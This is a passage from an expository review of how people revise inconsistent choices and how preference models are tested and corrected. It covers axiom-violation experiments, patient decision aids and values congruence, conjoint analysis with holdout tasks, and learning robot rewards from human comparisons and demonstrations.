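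The experiments also differed in which choices people could revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out placebo revisions because they feared the extra screens would tire people, so everyone who reached a revision screen had a conflict to fix. Herweg and colleagues let people revise every choice that was relevant to an axiom, whether or not it broke the axiom, and showed these choices together. Someone who sees that she has broken a rule twice in the same way may conclude that she doesn't want the rule, while two violations shown on separate screens may each look like a one-off mistake.

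Placebo revisions show how often people change their answers when they see no conflict, but they don't remove all the pressure to be consistent, because people may still take a real conflict as a request to fix something. Benjamin and colleagues suggest another placebo, in which researchers ask people whether they want to change a revised answer back. If many did, the first revisions would be hard to interpret as corrections.

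Finally, the way researchers display the gambles affects the number of violations. Herweg and colleagues found that 52% of people violated dominance at least once when the display showed how the two gambles' payments lined up. When another 112 people saw the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, none of them violated it. The lists may have removed a reason for regret or just made the better gamble easier to spot. Even with the plain lists, most clear-cut violations of the other three axioms were intentional.

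### Which side should give way?

These experiments don't justify a general rule about which side of a conflict is wrong. People readily correct some violations, particularly those of simple axioms, and stand by others. Someone who changes nothing may be tired, confused, indifferent or sure of both answers.

The three diagnostic methods mentioned in the first section don't settle the matter either. One test case is the common ratio effect, a relative of Allais's problem. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this combination, because the second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people with this pattern were choosing badly. Comparing the pattern with errors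 in similar tasks without risk suggested that they were. People's confidence in their choices suggested instead that those without the pattern were choosing badly. Checking whether people had misunderstood the gambles gave no reason to attribute the pattern to poor choices.

Bernheim and colleagues consider some of these results better evidence than others. They find that low confidence often means only that someone fears an unlucky outcome, and that the similarity to errors in risk-free tasks largely disappears among people who realise those tasks involve no risk. They also argue that when a planner might overrule people's choices, wrongly flagging a good choice is worse than missing a bad one.

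A system that learns values faces the same problem whenever it uses a consistent model to fill in what someone wants. Suppose it is given Savage's first two answers. If it treats the second as the error, it will set v above 0.909 and recommend Gamble 3. If it treats the first as the error, it will set v below 0.909 and recommend Gamble 2. Either way, the model is consistent but recommends a gamble that Savage had just turned down.

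The system should instead show him both answers and first ask neutrally, much as the retirement study did, whether the situations are different enough to justify different choices. It should make it equally easy to change either answer, reject the principle or leave everything alone. It should also ask about some answers that don't conflict, so that a question isn't always a sign of a mistake. When the implication comes from a fitted model rather than from two of his own answers, the model may be wrong.

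If the person leaves the conflict in place, the system can keep both answers, mark the model as unreliable for choices that depend on the conflict, and ask again when such a choice comes up. It shouldn't record the unresolved conflict as approval of either answer or as rejection of the principle. Savage would probably have told the system to recommend Gamble 3, but many of the people in Osnabrück who had read Allais's argument would have told it to keep recommending Gamble 4.

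## Does seeing the implications help patients choose in line with their values?

A man with a worn-out knee can have an operation or manage the pain with exercise and tablets. Neither is better for everyone, so the choice depends on what he cares about. Patient decision aids, often leaflets or websites, describe the options in cases like this. Some also calculate how well each option fits what the patient says matters to him.

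In a made-up example, a patient rates the importance of three things from 0 to 10. The decision aid already has a score for each treatment on the same three things. For each treatment, it multiplies each of his ratings by the matching score, adds up the results and divides by the sum of his ratings.

| | His rating | Operation | Exercise and tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less pain in a year's time | 9 | 9 | 5 |
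| Low risk of complications | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Quick return to normal life | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Fit | | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The aid shows him two bars, with exercise slightly ahead. Perhaps he is disappointed, thinks again, and lowers his rating for complications from 6 to 3. The operation then leads 6.8 to 6.6.

This is a simple form of multicriteria decision analysis. Most of the evidence below is about option scores of this kind, so we can learn little from it about whether a model would predict someone's choices in new cases.

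Researchers use the term "values clarification" for anything that helps a person sort out what matters to them in a health decision. Explicit methods have the patient do an exercise, such as rating, ranking or choosing. Implicit methods set out the benefits and harms of each option and leave the patient to weigh them.

### What two reviews found

Holly Witteman, a researcher at Laval University in Quebec, led the two main reviews of explicit methods. In *Effects of Design Features of Explicit Values Clarification Methods* (2016), Witteman, Gavaruzzi and colleagues looked at 20 evaluations to see which features seemed to help. Among other things, they noted whether a method presented trade-offs, let people add their own concerns, or showed the implications of their values, for example by displaying how well each option fits.

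The evaluations measured outcomes too different for a meta-analysis, so the reviewers classed each evaluation's results as positive, negative, or null or mixed, and looked for patterns. The most promising feature was showing people the implications of their values. Methods that did this seemed more likely to leave people better prepared to decide and better off afterwards.

Witteman and colleagues emphasised that this was a hypothesis, not a finding. Their count gave a trial of 30 people the same weight as a trial of 1,000. Only 3 of the 20 evaluations measured values congruence (whether choices match stated values), and only 4 followed people after the decision.

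They also suggested two ways a display might work. It may reinforce the option people would have chosen anyway, or it may work like tossing a coin and noticing whether the result pleases or disappoints you, as it did for the man with the bad knee. In the second case, the display helps even if it favors the wrong option, because people learn from their reaction to it.

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Witteman and colleagues found 33 articles describing trials of 43 explicit methods, and compared these methods with implicit ones or none. In the 11 trials that reported how many people chose against their stated values, explicit methods reduced that share by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6).

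Explicit methods also reduced decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations. Decisional conflict is a questionnaire measure of how uncertain, uninformed and unsupported people feel about a decision. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person who used one of these methods felt less conflicted than about 58% of those who didn't.

Multicriteria decision analysis did better on congruence than the other types of method. This is relevant because the reviewers defined the category by its display of how well the options fit a patient's ratings, as calculated by a model. They classed methods in which patients only rate what matters to them as rating scales.

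But when the same reviewers directly compared methods that showed people the implications of their values with methods that didn't, they found no significant difference in congruence or decisional conflict. With so few trials, they could easily have missed one. Neither comparison was randomised, since different teams had tested different methods on different decisions.

The evidence for the advantage of decision analysis is also limited. In the review's list of trials, only two entries for decision analysis mention findings on congruence. One is a trial with 407 parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child against flu, which found no effect on congruence. The other covers online experiments about an imaginary cancer, which found an increase. Witteman led both. The reviewers acknowledge that hypothetical decisions heavily influenced their main results.

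### Sliders, bars and an imaginary cancer

The largest of these online experiments shows more clearly what a display adds. In *Hold My Hand*, Witteman, Scherer and colleagues (2012) asked 2,033 American adults whether they would rather die or have a colostomy, in which the bowel empties through an opening in the abdomen. The participants then imagined having colon cancer and choosing between two operations that were identical except that one carried a 4% chance of a colostomy and the other an additional 4% chance of death. Someone who would rather have a colostomy than die should choose the first.

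One group chose straight away. The other four groups first used two sliders to express how much they valued avoiding a colostomy and avoiding death. For some, the sliders were linked, so moving one up moved the other down by the same amount. Some also saw two bars that rose and fell with the sliders to show how well each operation fitted their settings.

| Exercise before choosing | Chose against their earlier answer |
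|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Separate sliders | 23% |
| Separate sliders with bars | 18% |
| Linked sliders | 17% |
| Linked sliders with bars | 14% |

The separate sliders are a useful control because they had people think about the same two outcomes without showing them any implications. They made no difference, so rating one's values doesn't seem to be enough.

Linking the sliders helped at least as much as adding the bars. Averaged over both kinds of slider, the bars reduced mismatches by about 4 percentage points, and the link reduced them by about 5. The link stops people from rating both outcomes as extremely important, but it doesn't show them how well either operation fits. So at least half of the improvement from 23% to 14% seems to have come from a better way of asking people about their preferences.

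With roughly 400 people in each group, chance could explain the 5-point gap between separate sliders with and without bars. It is much less likely to explain the 9-point gap between the plain sliders and the version with both features.

This result may also help explain the null result in the 2021 review. The reviewers classified linked sliders without bars as "allocation of points" rather than decision analysis, and recorded that the sliders increased congruence. Methods that don't show patients how well each option fits their values can therefore increase congruence too.

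*What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?* (Witteman, Julien and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment as the last of six on the same imaginary decision, with 6,694 participants in total. Across the series, models that showed people which option matched their values made their choices more consistent with those values. Lists of pros and cons and plain rating scales didn't, though they did reduce decisional conflict, meaning people felt better about the decision.

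The researchers used an imaginary decision because they thought some of the methods might lead real patients to choose badly. The decision was also unusually simple, with two outcomes and equal probabilities, so the bars were unlikely to mislead anyone. But an aid for the knee patient has to combine several outcomes he has never experienced, and its scores depend on ratings that may not reflect what he wants.

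### Congruence can rise when the ratings are poor

Most people's ratings of their values don't reveal trade-offs. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed about 800 family practice patients, who rated statements about end-of-life care. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible, although a dying patient may have to choose between the two. Some ratings were barely related to the treatments people said they would want.

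If the man with the bad knee rates everything at 10, his aid puts exercise ahead by 7.7 to 5.3. This result is much clearer than the one from his more careful ratings, but it shows only which treatment has the higher average score. If he then chooses exercise, a researcher who checks his choice against his ratings will record it as in line with his values.

The test of congruence is circular. The aid calculates which option fits a person's ratings and shows it to them, and the researcher then uses the same ratings to decide whether their choice is congruent. Anyone who chooses the option shown passes the test, even if the ratings are poor.

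Suppose each patient faces two options, one of which suits him better. Without a display, 70% of patients choose that option, and their mistakes are independent of any errors in their ratings. With a display, a random half of the patients follow it, and the rest choose as before.

| | Ratings point to the better option for 60% | Ratings point to the better option for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent choices without display | 54% | 66% |
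| Congruent choices with display | 77% | 83% |
| Choices that suit the patient without display | 70% | 70% |
| Choices that suit the patient with display | 65% | 80% |

The display helps patients when the ratings are good but leaves them worse off when the ratings are poor. Yet congruence rises by 23 percentage points with poor ratings and only 17 with good ones, so the harmful display would look better in a trial that measured only congruence.

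Witteman and colleagues partly concede this point, writing that the apparent advantage of decision analysis may reflect similarities between the process and the outcome. This matters less in the experiment with 2,033 people, because the researchers scored choices against a question that participants had answered before they saw any sliders, so following the bars didn't guarantee a match. The question was blunt, but few people would say they preferred a colostomy to death and then, on reflection, prefer the extra risk of dying, so it is reasonable to count most of the mismatches as mistakes.

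A more recent experiment shows that the choice of measure can complicate the result. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, asked 282 people with experience of other cancers to imagine that they had early lung cancer and could have either surgery or precisely targeted radiotherapy. One group compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments. A program then showed them which features mattered most to them, but not which treatment fitted best. Another group ranked the features, and a third did neither before stating a preference.

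The odds of a congruent preference were about 2.4 times as high in the group that compared treatments as in the group that did neither exercise. But the researchers inferred the comparison group's values from their comparisons and everyone else's from a ranking. The group that did neither exercise completed this ranking only after stating a preference. If comparisons measure values better than rankings do, congruence would be higher in the comparison group even if comparing treatments didn't change anyone's preference.

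The exercise did seem to affect preferences. On a 10-point scale between the two treatments, the average was 5.0 in the group that compared treatments and 6.3 in the group that did neither exercise. But the exercise didn't make people feel clearer about their values or less conflicted. Yılmaz and colleagues added the congruence measure only after collecting the data, so it is best to treat the congruence result as exploratory. Van Til, Peay and colleagues similarly conclude in *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* that the evidence on such methods is limited and mixed.

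Even perfect congruence wouldn't show that a patient had chosen well. Shaffer and Hulsey (2009), in *Are patient decision aids effective?*, distinguish between coherence, where a person's judgements fit together, and correspondence, where they fit the facts. Congruence tests coherence. Patients also have to predict how they would feel in a state of health they have never experienced, and people tend to underestimate how well they would adapt. Patients on dialysis, for example, have a better quality of life than people without a chronic illness expect. A man who overestimates how much incontinence would bother him can choose in perfect agreement with his ratings and still turn down the treatment that would have suited him better.

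### Do patients regret their choices less?

Asking patients again later avoids much of the circularity, because using an aid doesn't guarantee that they will still be happy with their choice after a year. The usual regret questionnaire includes an item on whether they would make the same choice again, which comes close to measuring lasting endorsement.

The most relevant trial followed 156 men with early prostate cancer (Feldman-Stewart, Tong and colleagues, 2012, *The Impact of Explicit Values Clarification Exercises in a Patient Decision Aid*). Of these, 75 used a computer program with structured information about their treatment options, and the other 81 used a version that also helped them clarify their values. In that version, the men ranked the features that affected their decision and then used bars to work out how much each one mattered (Feldman-Stewart, Brundage and colleagues, 2010,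 *The Impact of Values Clarification in a Decision Aid*).

The exercises seemed to make no difference on the day. Decisional conflict fell by about 8 points in both groups. Three months after treatment, regret was also similar, at 7.7 with information only and 7.2 with the exercises, on a scale from 5 to 25. After more than a year, it had risen to 8.5 with information only but was still 7.2 with the exercises.

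This is encouraging because the men were making real decisions and the researchers waited long enough to see how those decisions turned out. But the difference was only 1.3 points and barely reached statistical significance (p = .047), in a trial with several outcomes measured at several times. More of the men who did the exercises were married (86%, compared with 72%), which could also have affected how they felt later. The 2021 review classifies the method as decision analysis, but the trial tested the exercises as a package, so it can't show whether the men benefited from seeing how well each option fit their values.

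The 2021 review lists five trials that report on regret, including this one. In three, people who clarified their values had less regret, and in the other two there was no difference. One of those two trials involved 374 women choosing a treatment for abnormal uterine bleeding. It found no difference in their satisfaction with treatment either.

There is much more evidence on decision aids as a whole. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review published by the medical research network Cochrane, covers 209 trials that compared aids with usual care. People who used an aid were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, but they didn't regret their decisions any less. The aids also gave people information that usual care may not have provided, so the review doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the implications of one's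 preferences.

Regret is also an imperfect test. A patient may regret a sensible choice because the operation went badly, or be happy with a careless one because it went well. In a randomised trial, such luck should balance out between the groups, but it adds noise that could hide a modest benefit. People who adapt to almost any outcome may also feel little regret whatever they chose. The lack of a difference in regret is therefore weak evidence that aids don't help, but it is a good reason not to treat higher congruence as proof that they do.

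### When the patient disagrees with the score

Suppose the man with the bad knee sees that exercise fits his ratings better and chooses the operation anyway. He lives alone on the third floor and wants to stop worrying about the stairs, a concern the aid's questions didn't cover.

His refusal would be useful evidence in value learning that the model lacked a feature, but in a trial of decision aids it would count as an incongruent choice, and so as a failure. A researcher who looks only at the total can't tell him apart from a patient who misunderstood the display.

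The 2016 review by Witteman and colleagues includes a trial with people newly diagnosed with high blood pressure. Congruence between values and choices was low among those who used decision analysis, and the trial didn't measure it in the others. The patients may have ignored their own values, or the decision model may have misrepresented those values.

Decision aids are designed to help a patient make one decision, so a model of his values serves no purpose in them afterwards, and many collect too little information to build one. Crossnohere, Negash and colleagues (2025), in *Values Clarification Methods in Decision Support Tools for Lung Cancer Screening*, found that only 13 of 32 tools used an explicit values clarification method. When a tool calculates how well the options fit a patient's values, he can often correct the weights by changing his ratings and seeing how the scores change.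 But if the designers fixed the list of attributes in advance, he may be unable to add one. Only one of the 20 evaluations in the 2016 review tested a method that supported patients in gradually discovering their values.

When a patient leans towards the option with the lower score, an aid could include the question "Does anything matter to you that isn't on this list?" to reveal more about their values. The man could add the stairs, rate their importance and look at the bars again. Researchers would then need to test the model on choices he hadn't yet made, such as whether he would still want the operation if the waiting list were a year long, to find out whether the change had improved the model or just made its scores match the option he already preferred.

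## What does conjoint analysis show about feedback to respondents?

Market researchers routinely test their value models on held-out choices, which most trials of decision aids don't do. Their main method is conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature of a product adds to or subtracts from its appeal. Respondents in a standard conjoint study never see the model's estimates of their preferences, so much of the evidence below is about what people learn from answering questions, not from feedback.

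### A pair of headphones

Suppose a company wants to know how a customer weighs battery life against price in wireless headphones. In the terms used by *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), battery life and price are attributes, and the values each can take, such as 20 hours or £100, are levels. A profile is one combination of levels, so three levels of each attribute give nine profiles. The customer sees a few profiles at a time and picks the one she would buy. After a dozen or so of these choice tasks, the researcher estimates a part-worth for every level, which is the value of that level to her. In this made-up example, they are:

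| Battery life | Part-worth | Price | Part-worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | −1.0 | £50 | 1.0 |
| 20 hours | 0.1 | £100 | 0.2 |
| 30 hours | 0.9 | £150 | −1.2 |

(Only the differences within an attribute matter, so researchers often make each attribute's part-worths add up to zero.)

The utility of a profile is the sum of its part-worths. A basic pair with 10 hours for £50 scores 0, a middling pair with 20 hours for £100 scores 0.3, and the best pair, with 30 hours for £150, scores −0.3. The multinomial logit extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to several. It raises e to the power of each utility, then divides each result by the total of all three. This gives her a 44% chance of choosing the middling pair, a 32% chance of choosing the basic pair and a 24% chance of choosing the best pair.

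The same numbers imply judgements that she has never made. Thirty hours for £100 and 20 hours for £50 both score 1.1, so the model rates them as equally good. She might disagree, but nobody asks her whether she does.

If someone did, her reaction could be hard to interpret. A dozen choices are rarely enough to estimate every part-worth for one person, so researchers often use hierarchical Bayes, which fits everyone's answers together. It pulls each person's estimates towards the group average, most strongly where her own answers give little information. An implied choice may therefore partly reflect what other customers want.

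### Holdout tasks are not feedback

In *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*, Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024) surveyed 278 people about pizza menus and then had them pick one of 16 menus from a local restaurant. This final choice was a holdout task, which market researchers set aside to test a model's predictions. A prediction counted as correct if the person picked the menu that the model ranked highest for them. Predictions from a standard conjoint survey with real pizza at stake were correct 22% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing.

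In a holdout task, the person answers a question without seeing the model's prediction, so the prediction can't influence her. A feedback stage shows her the prediction so that she can correct it, but her answer is then no longer a fair test of the model. Suppose a model would correctly predict 60% of someone's choices if she didn't see its predictions. If she does see them, and accepts whatever it predicts in a random 30% of cases, the hit rate rises to 72% even though the model is no better.

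### Asking whether a feature is unacceptable

One widely used method, adaptive choice-based conjoint, does show respondents an inference drawn from their answers. Sawtooth Software, which sells it, describes it in *The Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint (ACBC) Technical Paper* (2014). The company suspected that people in standard surveys don't weigh every attribute. Respondents spent only 12 to 15 seconds on each choice task once they had warmed up. In one study with nine attributes, a rule based on at most four levels could explain 85% of respondents' choices.

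An adaptive interview has three main parts. The respondent first builds her preferred product from a list of priced features. The program then generates similar products, and she marks each one as "a possibility" or "not a possibility". Finally, she sees the possibilities in groups of three and picks one from each group until a single product remains.

During the second part, the program looks for levels that the customer seems to avoid. If, after a few screens, she has turned down every pair of headphones above £100, the program asks whether any price above £100 would be completely unacceptable. It also looks for attributes where she has accepted only one level, and asks whether that level is a must-have.

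If she says yes to the price limit, the program stops showing her headphones above £100. It marks any upcoming ones above that price "not a possibility" and generates cheaper replacements. In Sawtooth Software's example, a respondent who has judged ten products confirms that she will consider only one brand, which rules out eight of the upcoming products. The fitting step treats a product marked "not a possibility" as a rejection, so one confirmation can count as eight rejections.

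The model is still a sum of part-worths, however, so it can't represent her price limit as a rule, only as a part-worth so negative that other features can't make up for it. With two attributes, if she considers only headphones with a utility above zero, a part-worth of −1.2 for £150 already excludes every £150 pair, because the best battery adds only 0.9. With ten attributes, the other features might add up to much more than 1.2, and the model could then predict that she would consider a pair she had ruled out.

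If she says no when asked whether a high price is unacceptable, the program adds no limit. Expensive headphones can keep appearing, and her reactions to them go into the model as usual. Her answer itself seems to go unused, because the model is fitted to the product she built, her judgements of which products are possibilities, and her choices in the final rounds, none of which records it.

Sawtooth Software was more worried that people would say yes to a limit they didn't really have. In an older method, people were quick to call levels unacceptable when they probably just disliked them. The adaptive program therefore offers only limits that fit the person's previous answers, and lets her choose only one per screen. This caution is sensible because a yes is hard to undo. Once the customer confirms a limit, she won't see the £120 pair that might have changed her mind, much like the hiker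 whose planner enforced an untested limit on risk.

These screens are only a partial feedback stage. The program finds the limit by scanning the respondent's answers for a pattern, and it never shows her a choice that her part-worths imply.

### How well the adaptive version predicts

Sawtooth Software ran four studies comparing adaptive surveys with standard ones. Two of them, on laptops and houses, assigned people to surveys at random and used a demanding holdout task, in which respondents chose between the winners of earlier holdout tasks. For laptops, the adaptive survey predicted 61% of these choices and the standard survey predicted 50%. For houses, the figures were 44% and 37%. But the adaptive survey also took twice as long for laptops and 50% longer for houses. In a study of fast-food drive-throughs, the company made the standard survey take 25% longer than the adaptive one, and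 the two predicted equally well. That study had only four attributes and an easier kind of holdout task, so the extra time may not fully explain why the standard survey did as well.

Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues compared the two methods in an online experiment with 422 people, who answered questions about food processors. Half of the groups knew that their answers might determine which product they received. The table gives hit rates on three holdout tasks.

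| Holdout task | Standard, imaginary | Standard, real stakes | Adaptive, imaginary | Adaptive, real stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of 10 products | 19% | 26% | 38% | 41% |
| Choose one of 6 products | 26% | 34% | 39% | 50% |
| Choose one of 6 products or none | 23% | 37% | 35% | 46% |

The adaptive survey did better in every comparison where the stakes were the same. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that the confirmation screens helped, because people in the adaptive groups also built their own product, judged others like it and went through the final rounds. A single part of the interview can make a large difference. In another of the team's experiments, on PlayStation bundles, an optional last part asking how likely people were to buy a few of the products raised the hit rate by 12 percentage points. To isolate the effect of the confirmation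 screens, researchers would have to switch them off for a random half of respondents.

Holdout tasks are also survey questions. Chapman and Alford (2014), in *Comparing results of CBC and ACBC with real product selection*, had every respondent complete both a standard and an adaptive choice-based survey about computer accessories, and compared the results with market data. The two methods gave broadly similar estimates, although estimated price sensitivity was higher in the adaptive survey.

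### Practice before words

People can learn about their own preferences without anyone showing them a model. *Recommending Products When Consumers Learn Their Preference Weights* (Dzyabura and Hauser, 2019) gives the example of a shopper who test-drives some cars and finds that she had undervalued boot space and overvalued sunroofs. This changes how good every car looks to her, including those she hasn't driven.

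In *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, Hauser, Dong and Ding (2014) tested whether realistic survey tasks have a similar effect. They ran one experiment on cars, whose attributes had 53 levels in total, and another on mobile phones, whose attributes had 22. Everyone completed three tasks with real incentives: making decisions about products, as in conjoint analysis; filling in Casemap, a structured questionnaire about their preferences; and describing their preferences freely. The order rotated, so some people described their preferences before making any realistic decisions and others afterwards. One to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone which cars or phones they would consider.

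The results suggest that working through difficult, realistic decisions helped people describe their preferences more accurately and in ways that still held weeks later. Describing their preferences too early seemed to make people worse at describing them later, even after they had had a chance to reflect. Their comments and response times fitted this explanation.

The delay makes this more convincing than a test at the end of the same survey, where people may repeat what they just said. But the later answers were about what people would consider, not what they bought.

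The order of questions may therefore matter for value learning too. If a system starts by asking someone for weights or rules, she might settle on a poor description of her values before she has thought about any cases. The participants at 412 Food Rescue compared pairs of recipients before they wrote their rules, which is the order these results support.

Hauser and colleagues' participants improved without seeing a fitted model. A feedback stage might therefore help simply by making people think about realistic cases.

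### Part-worths that drift

Asking respondents too many questions can make a model of their preferences worse. *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed an experiment that tracked the eyes of 70 people while they made 20 choices, each between four Dell computers with six attributes. People looked at 77% of the information on the first question but only 61% on the last, and they focused increasingly on a few attributes. The estimated part-worth of a larger screen was higher than that of a smaller one until about question 8, but this difference disappeared as the researchers added later answers.

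Each person also made one separate choice between six computers, either before or after the other 20. This choice was 20 times as likely as any of the others to decide the prize, so people had good reason to take it seriously. When it came last, the model predicted it best when fitted to only the first six of the 20 answers, giving the chosen computer an average probability of 69%. When it came first, the best average was 56%, after just three answers. Adding more answers made the predictions worse in both cases.

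One test choice from each of 70 people is not enough to justify a rule like "stop after six questions". Everyone also saw the 20 questions in the same order, so some of the change may be due to which computers appeared later. Still, the changes in where people looked statistically accounted for part of the fall in accuracy. This suggests that people were learning shortcuts for getting through the survey that they didn't use when more was at stake.

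Hauser and colleagues found that people benefit from working through decisions, while Li and colleagues found that later answers can mislead. Both could be right, because the first study used three different, demanding tasks and the second repeated one kind of question 20 times. Li and colleagues suggest varying the format or adding breaks. Adaptive surveys vary the format. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues found that later decisions in these surveys tended to improve predictions further, whereas long standard surveys didn't necessarily predict best.

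This complicates the first section's recommendation to compare a feedback stage with the same amount of time spent on ordinary questions. If the extra questions make the model worse, the feedback stage could look better even if it doesn't help. Researchers could guard against this by adding a group that stops early, with neither feedback nor extra questions.

Drift also means that a system shouldn't automatically trust the newer of two conflicting answers. If the headphone customer's twentieth answer gives less weight to battery life than her third did, she may just have stopped reading that line.

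### Tools that give patients their results

In medicine, people who take a preference survey usually see some of what it found about them. A review by Van Til and colleagues, published in August 2026, covered 50 studies of tools that measure patients' preferences to help them make a decision. In 45 of these studies, participants received personalised information about their preferences. Such information can range from a list of the features that matter most to a patient, as in the lung cancer experiment by Yılmaz and colleagues, to a score for each treatment.

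The most common method, used in 16 studies, was adaptive conjoint analysis. It is an older relative of the adaptive surveys above and uses a person's previous answers to decide what to ask next (Sawtooth Software, *The ACA/Web v6.0 Technical Paper*, 2007). Nine studies used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare attributes two at a time and say how much more one matters than the other. Six used simple ranking.

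Most of the 50 studies in the review reported that the tools were practical and that participants had a good experience, though some found them complex. But only 13 of the studies were experiments. The review doesn't name a best method, and the studies differed too much in design and reporting to support general conclusions about whether the tools improve decisions.

At most five of these studies did not show people their results, so even with better reporting, we could learn little from this literature about whether showing results helps. The studies most often measured decisional conflict and values congruence, neither of which shows whether a model would predict a patient's next choice. Medical studies therefore often give feedback but include few tests on held-out choices, while market research often runs such tests but rarely shows respondents their results.

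None of the studies above randomly assigned whether people saw the choices that a conjoint model predicted for them. The colostomy experiment in the previous section comes closest, but its bars came from people's slider settings, not from a model fitted to their choices.

Market researchers could easily add the missing experiment to an ordinary survey. After ten choice tasks, a random third of respondents would see the model's predictions for five new tasks and correct any that looked wrong. Another third would answer the same five tasks without seeing the predictions, and the rest would skip them. Everyone would then complete the same holdout tasks, and a fresh set a few weeks later. If the model predicted the first group's choices no better than the second group's, showing people its predictions would have improved its accuracy no more than asking five more questions.

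## Does watching what a robot has learned help people correct it?

A robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The straight path takes the cup over the keyboard, and the path round the laptop is 15 cm longer. In a made-up reward function, the robot loses 1 point for every centimetre it travels and p points for passing over the laptop, so it goes round whenever p is above 15.

A rollout shows a choice implied by what the robot has learned. If the arm swings over the keyboard, someone watching can see that p is too low and object. If it goes round, she learns only that p is above 15. She may think that protecting a laptop justifies a detour of a metre, which would put p at 100, but a robot with p at 16 would look fine until it faced a detour of 20 cm. She also sees only the path the robot took, so she has to imagine the ones it rejected.

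The path depends on more than the reward function, too. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn high reward, and it can learn badly from a good reward function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, point out other drawbacks of judging rewards by rollouts. Designers must first train an agent, which takes a lot of computing, and they may end up tuning the reward to suit one learning algorithm or test environment.

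### Judging clips while the agent learns

Training agents from human comparisons already involves a loop of this kind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing the agents the score. Each agent tried to maximise the reward predicted by its current reward model. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. The program then refitted the model to all the comparisons so far, and the agent kept learning from the updated model. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

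To test whether collecting feedback throughout training mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents using only comparisons collected at the start. These agents did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so comparisons of early clips provide little information about the situations it reaches later.

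In this test, a program made the comparisons by picking whichever clip had the higher true score. It couldn't gain insight from watching the agent, so the loop must have helped by supplying answers about more relevant cases. The result is a good reason to keep asking about an agent's current behaviour, and ReQueST extends the idea to imagined behaviour. But the result doesn't show that watching helps people work out what is wrong.

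### How a robot can find a neglected feature

The coffee-carrying study by Merker and colleagues tests this more directly. Their robot first looks for features that people neglected in their demonstrations. Suppose that in three demonstrations the cup passes the laptop at 15, 40 and 60 cm and tilts by 2, 3 and 2 degrees. Centimetres and degrees aren't comparable, so these numbers alone don't show that the distance varied more than the tilt.

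The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators who care about different combinations of features, and record how much each feature varies when a demonstrator attends to it and when she ignores it. If distances as scattered as 15, 40 and 60 cm are common among simulated demonstrators who ignore the laptop and rare among the others, the real person probably neglected it. The robot compares every possible set of neglected features in this way:

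P(set given the variances) ∝ P(set) × P(variance of feature 1 given the set) × P(variance of feature 2 given the set) × …

A language model supplies the first term by judging which features matter for the task, so the robot doesn't ask about a fork that nobody cares about. The robot then asks about the flagged features, in case the person really is indifferent to them.

In simulations that started with ten demonstrations, the robot generally learned the true reward faster when up to five additional demonstrations focused on the flagged features than when they focused on random features. The advantage was less clear for the cup's height above the table, because demonstrators who attended to the other features tended to keep the cup low anyway, so there was less to correct.

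### Showing the behaviour or naming the problem

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm by guiding it with their hands. Everyone knew the four goals, which were to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid electronics, and avoid people. In each task, the earlier demonstrations had neglected one of these goals. Each person gave three new demonstrations per task and tried all three conditions below.

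| Condition | What the robot did before the demonstrations | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Asked for a demonstration | −0.018 |
| Rollout | Moved the way it had learned to, then asked | −0.016 |
| Explanation | Named the feature it was uncertain about, then asked | +0.021 |

Normalised reward measures how good the motions favoured by the learned reward function actually are, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst motions. The changes are small on this scale, but the explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < .001). Watching a rollout was no better than having no guidance. Afterwards, people often reported that they had focused on the wrong feature.

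The rollout was at some disadvantage because people saw only one, and a single path may not make the problem obvious. The explanation, by contrast, was always correct because the researchers had chosen the neglected feature themselves. In practice, the robot would sometimes name the wrong feature and draw people's attention away from the real problem.

The explanation also changed how the robot used the demonstrations. Because the robot had told people which feature to focus on, it relied on the new demonstrations mainly for that feature and on the old ones for everything else. In the other two conditions, it gave all features equal weight. When the researchers removed the weighting, the change after an explanation fell to −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Most of the gain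 therefore seems to have come from how the robot weighted the demonstrations, though with 12 people the study could have missed a modest improvement in the demonstrations themselves.

The weighting probably mattered because people became less careful about features the robot hadn't named. When the robot asked them to focus on staying away from people, the distance they kept from the laptop varied about three times as much between participants as in the other conditions. A robot that treated those distances as deliberate choices would draw the wrong conclusion about laptops.

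This suggests an easy way to improve rollouts. After watching one, the person could say which feature she plans to correct, and the robot could weight her demonstrations accordingly. If she picked the wrong feature, the real problem would remain, but the robot would at least rely on the part of her demonstration that she meant as a correction.

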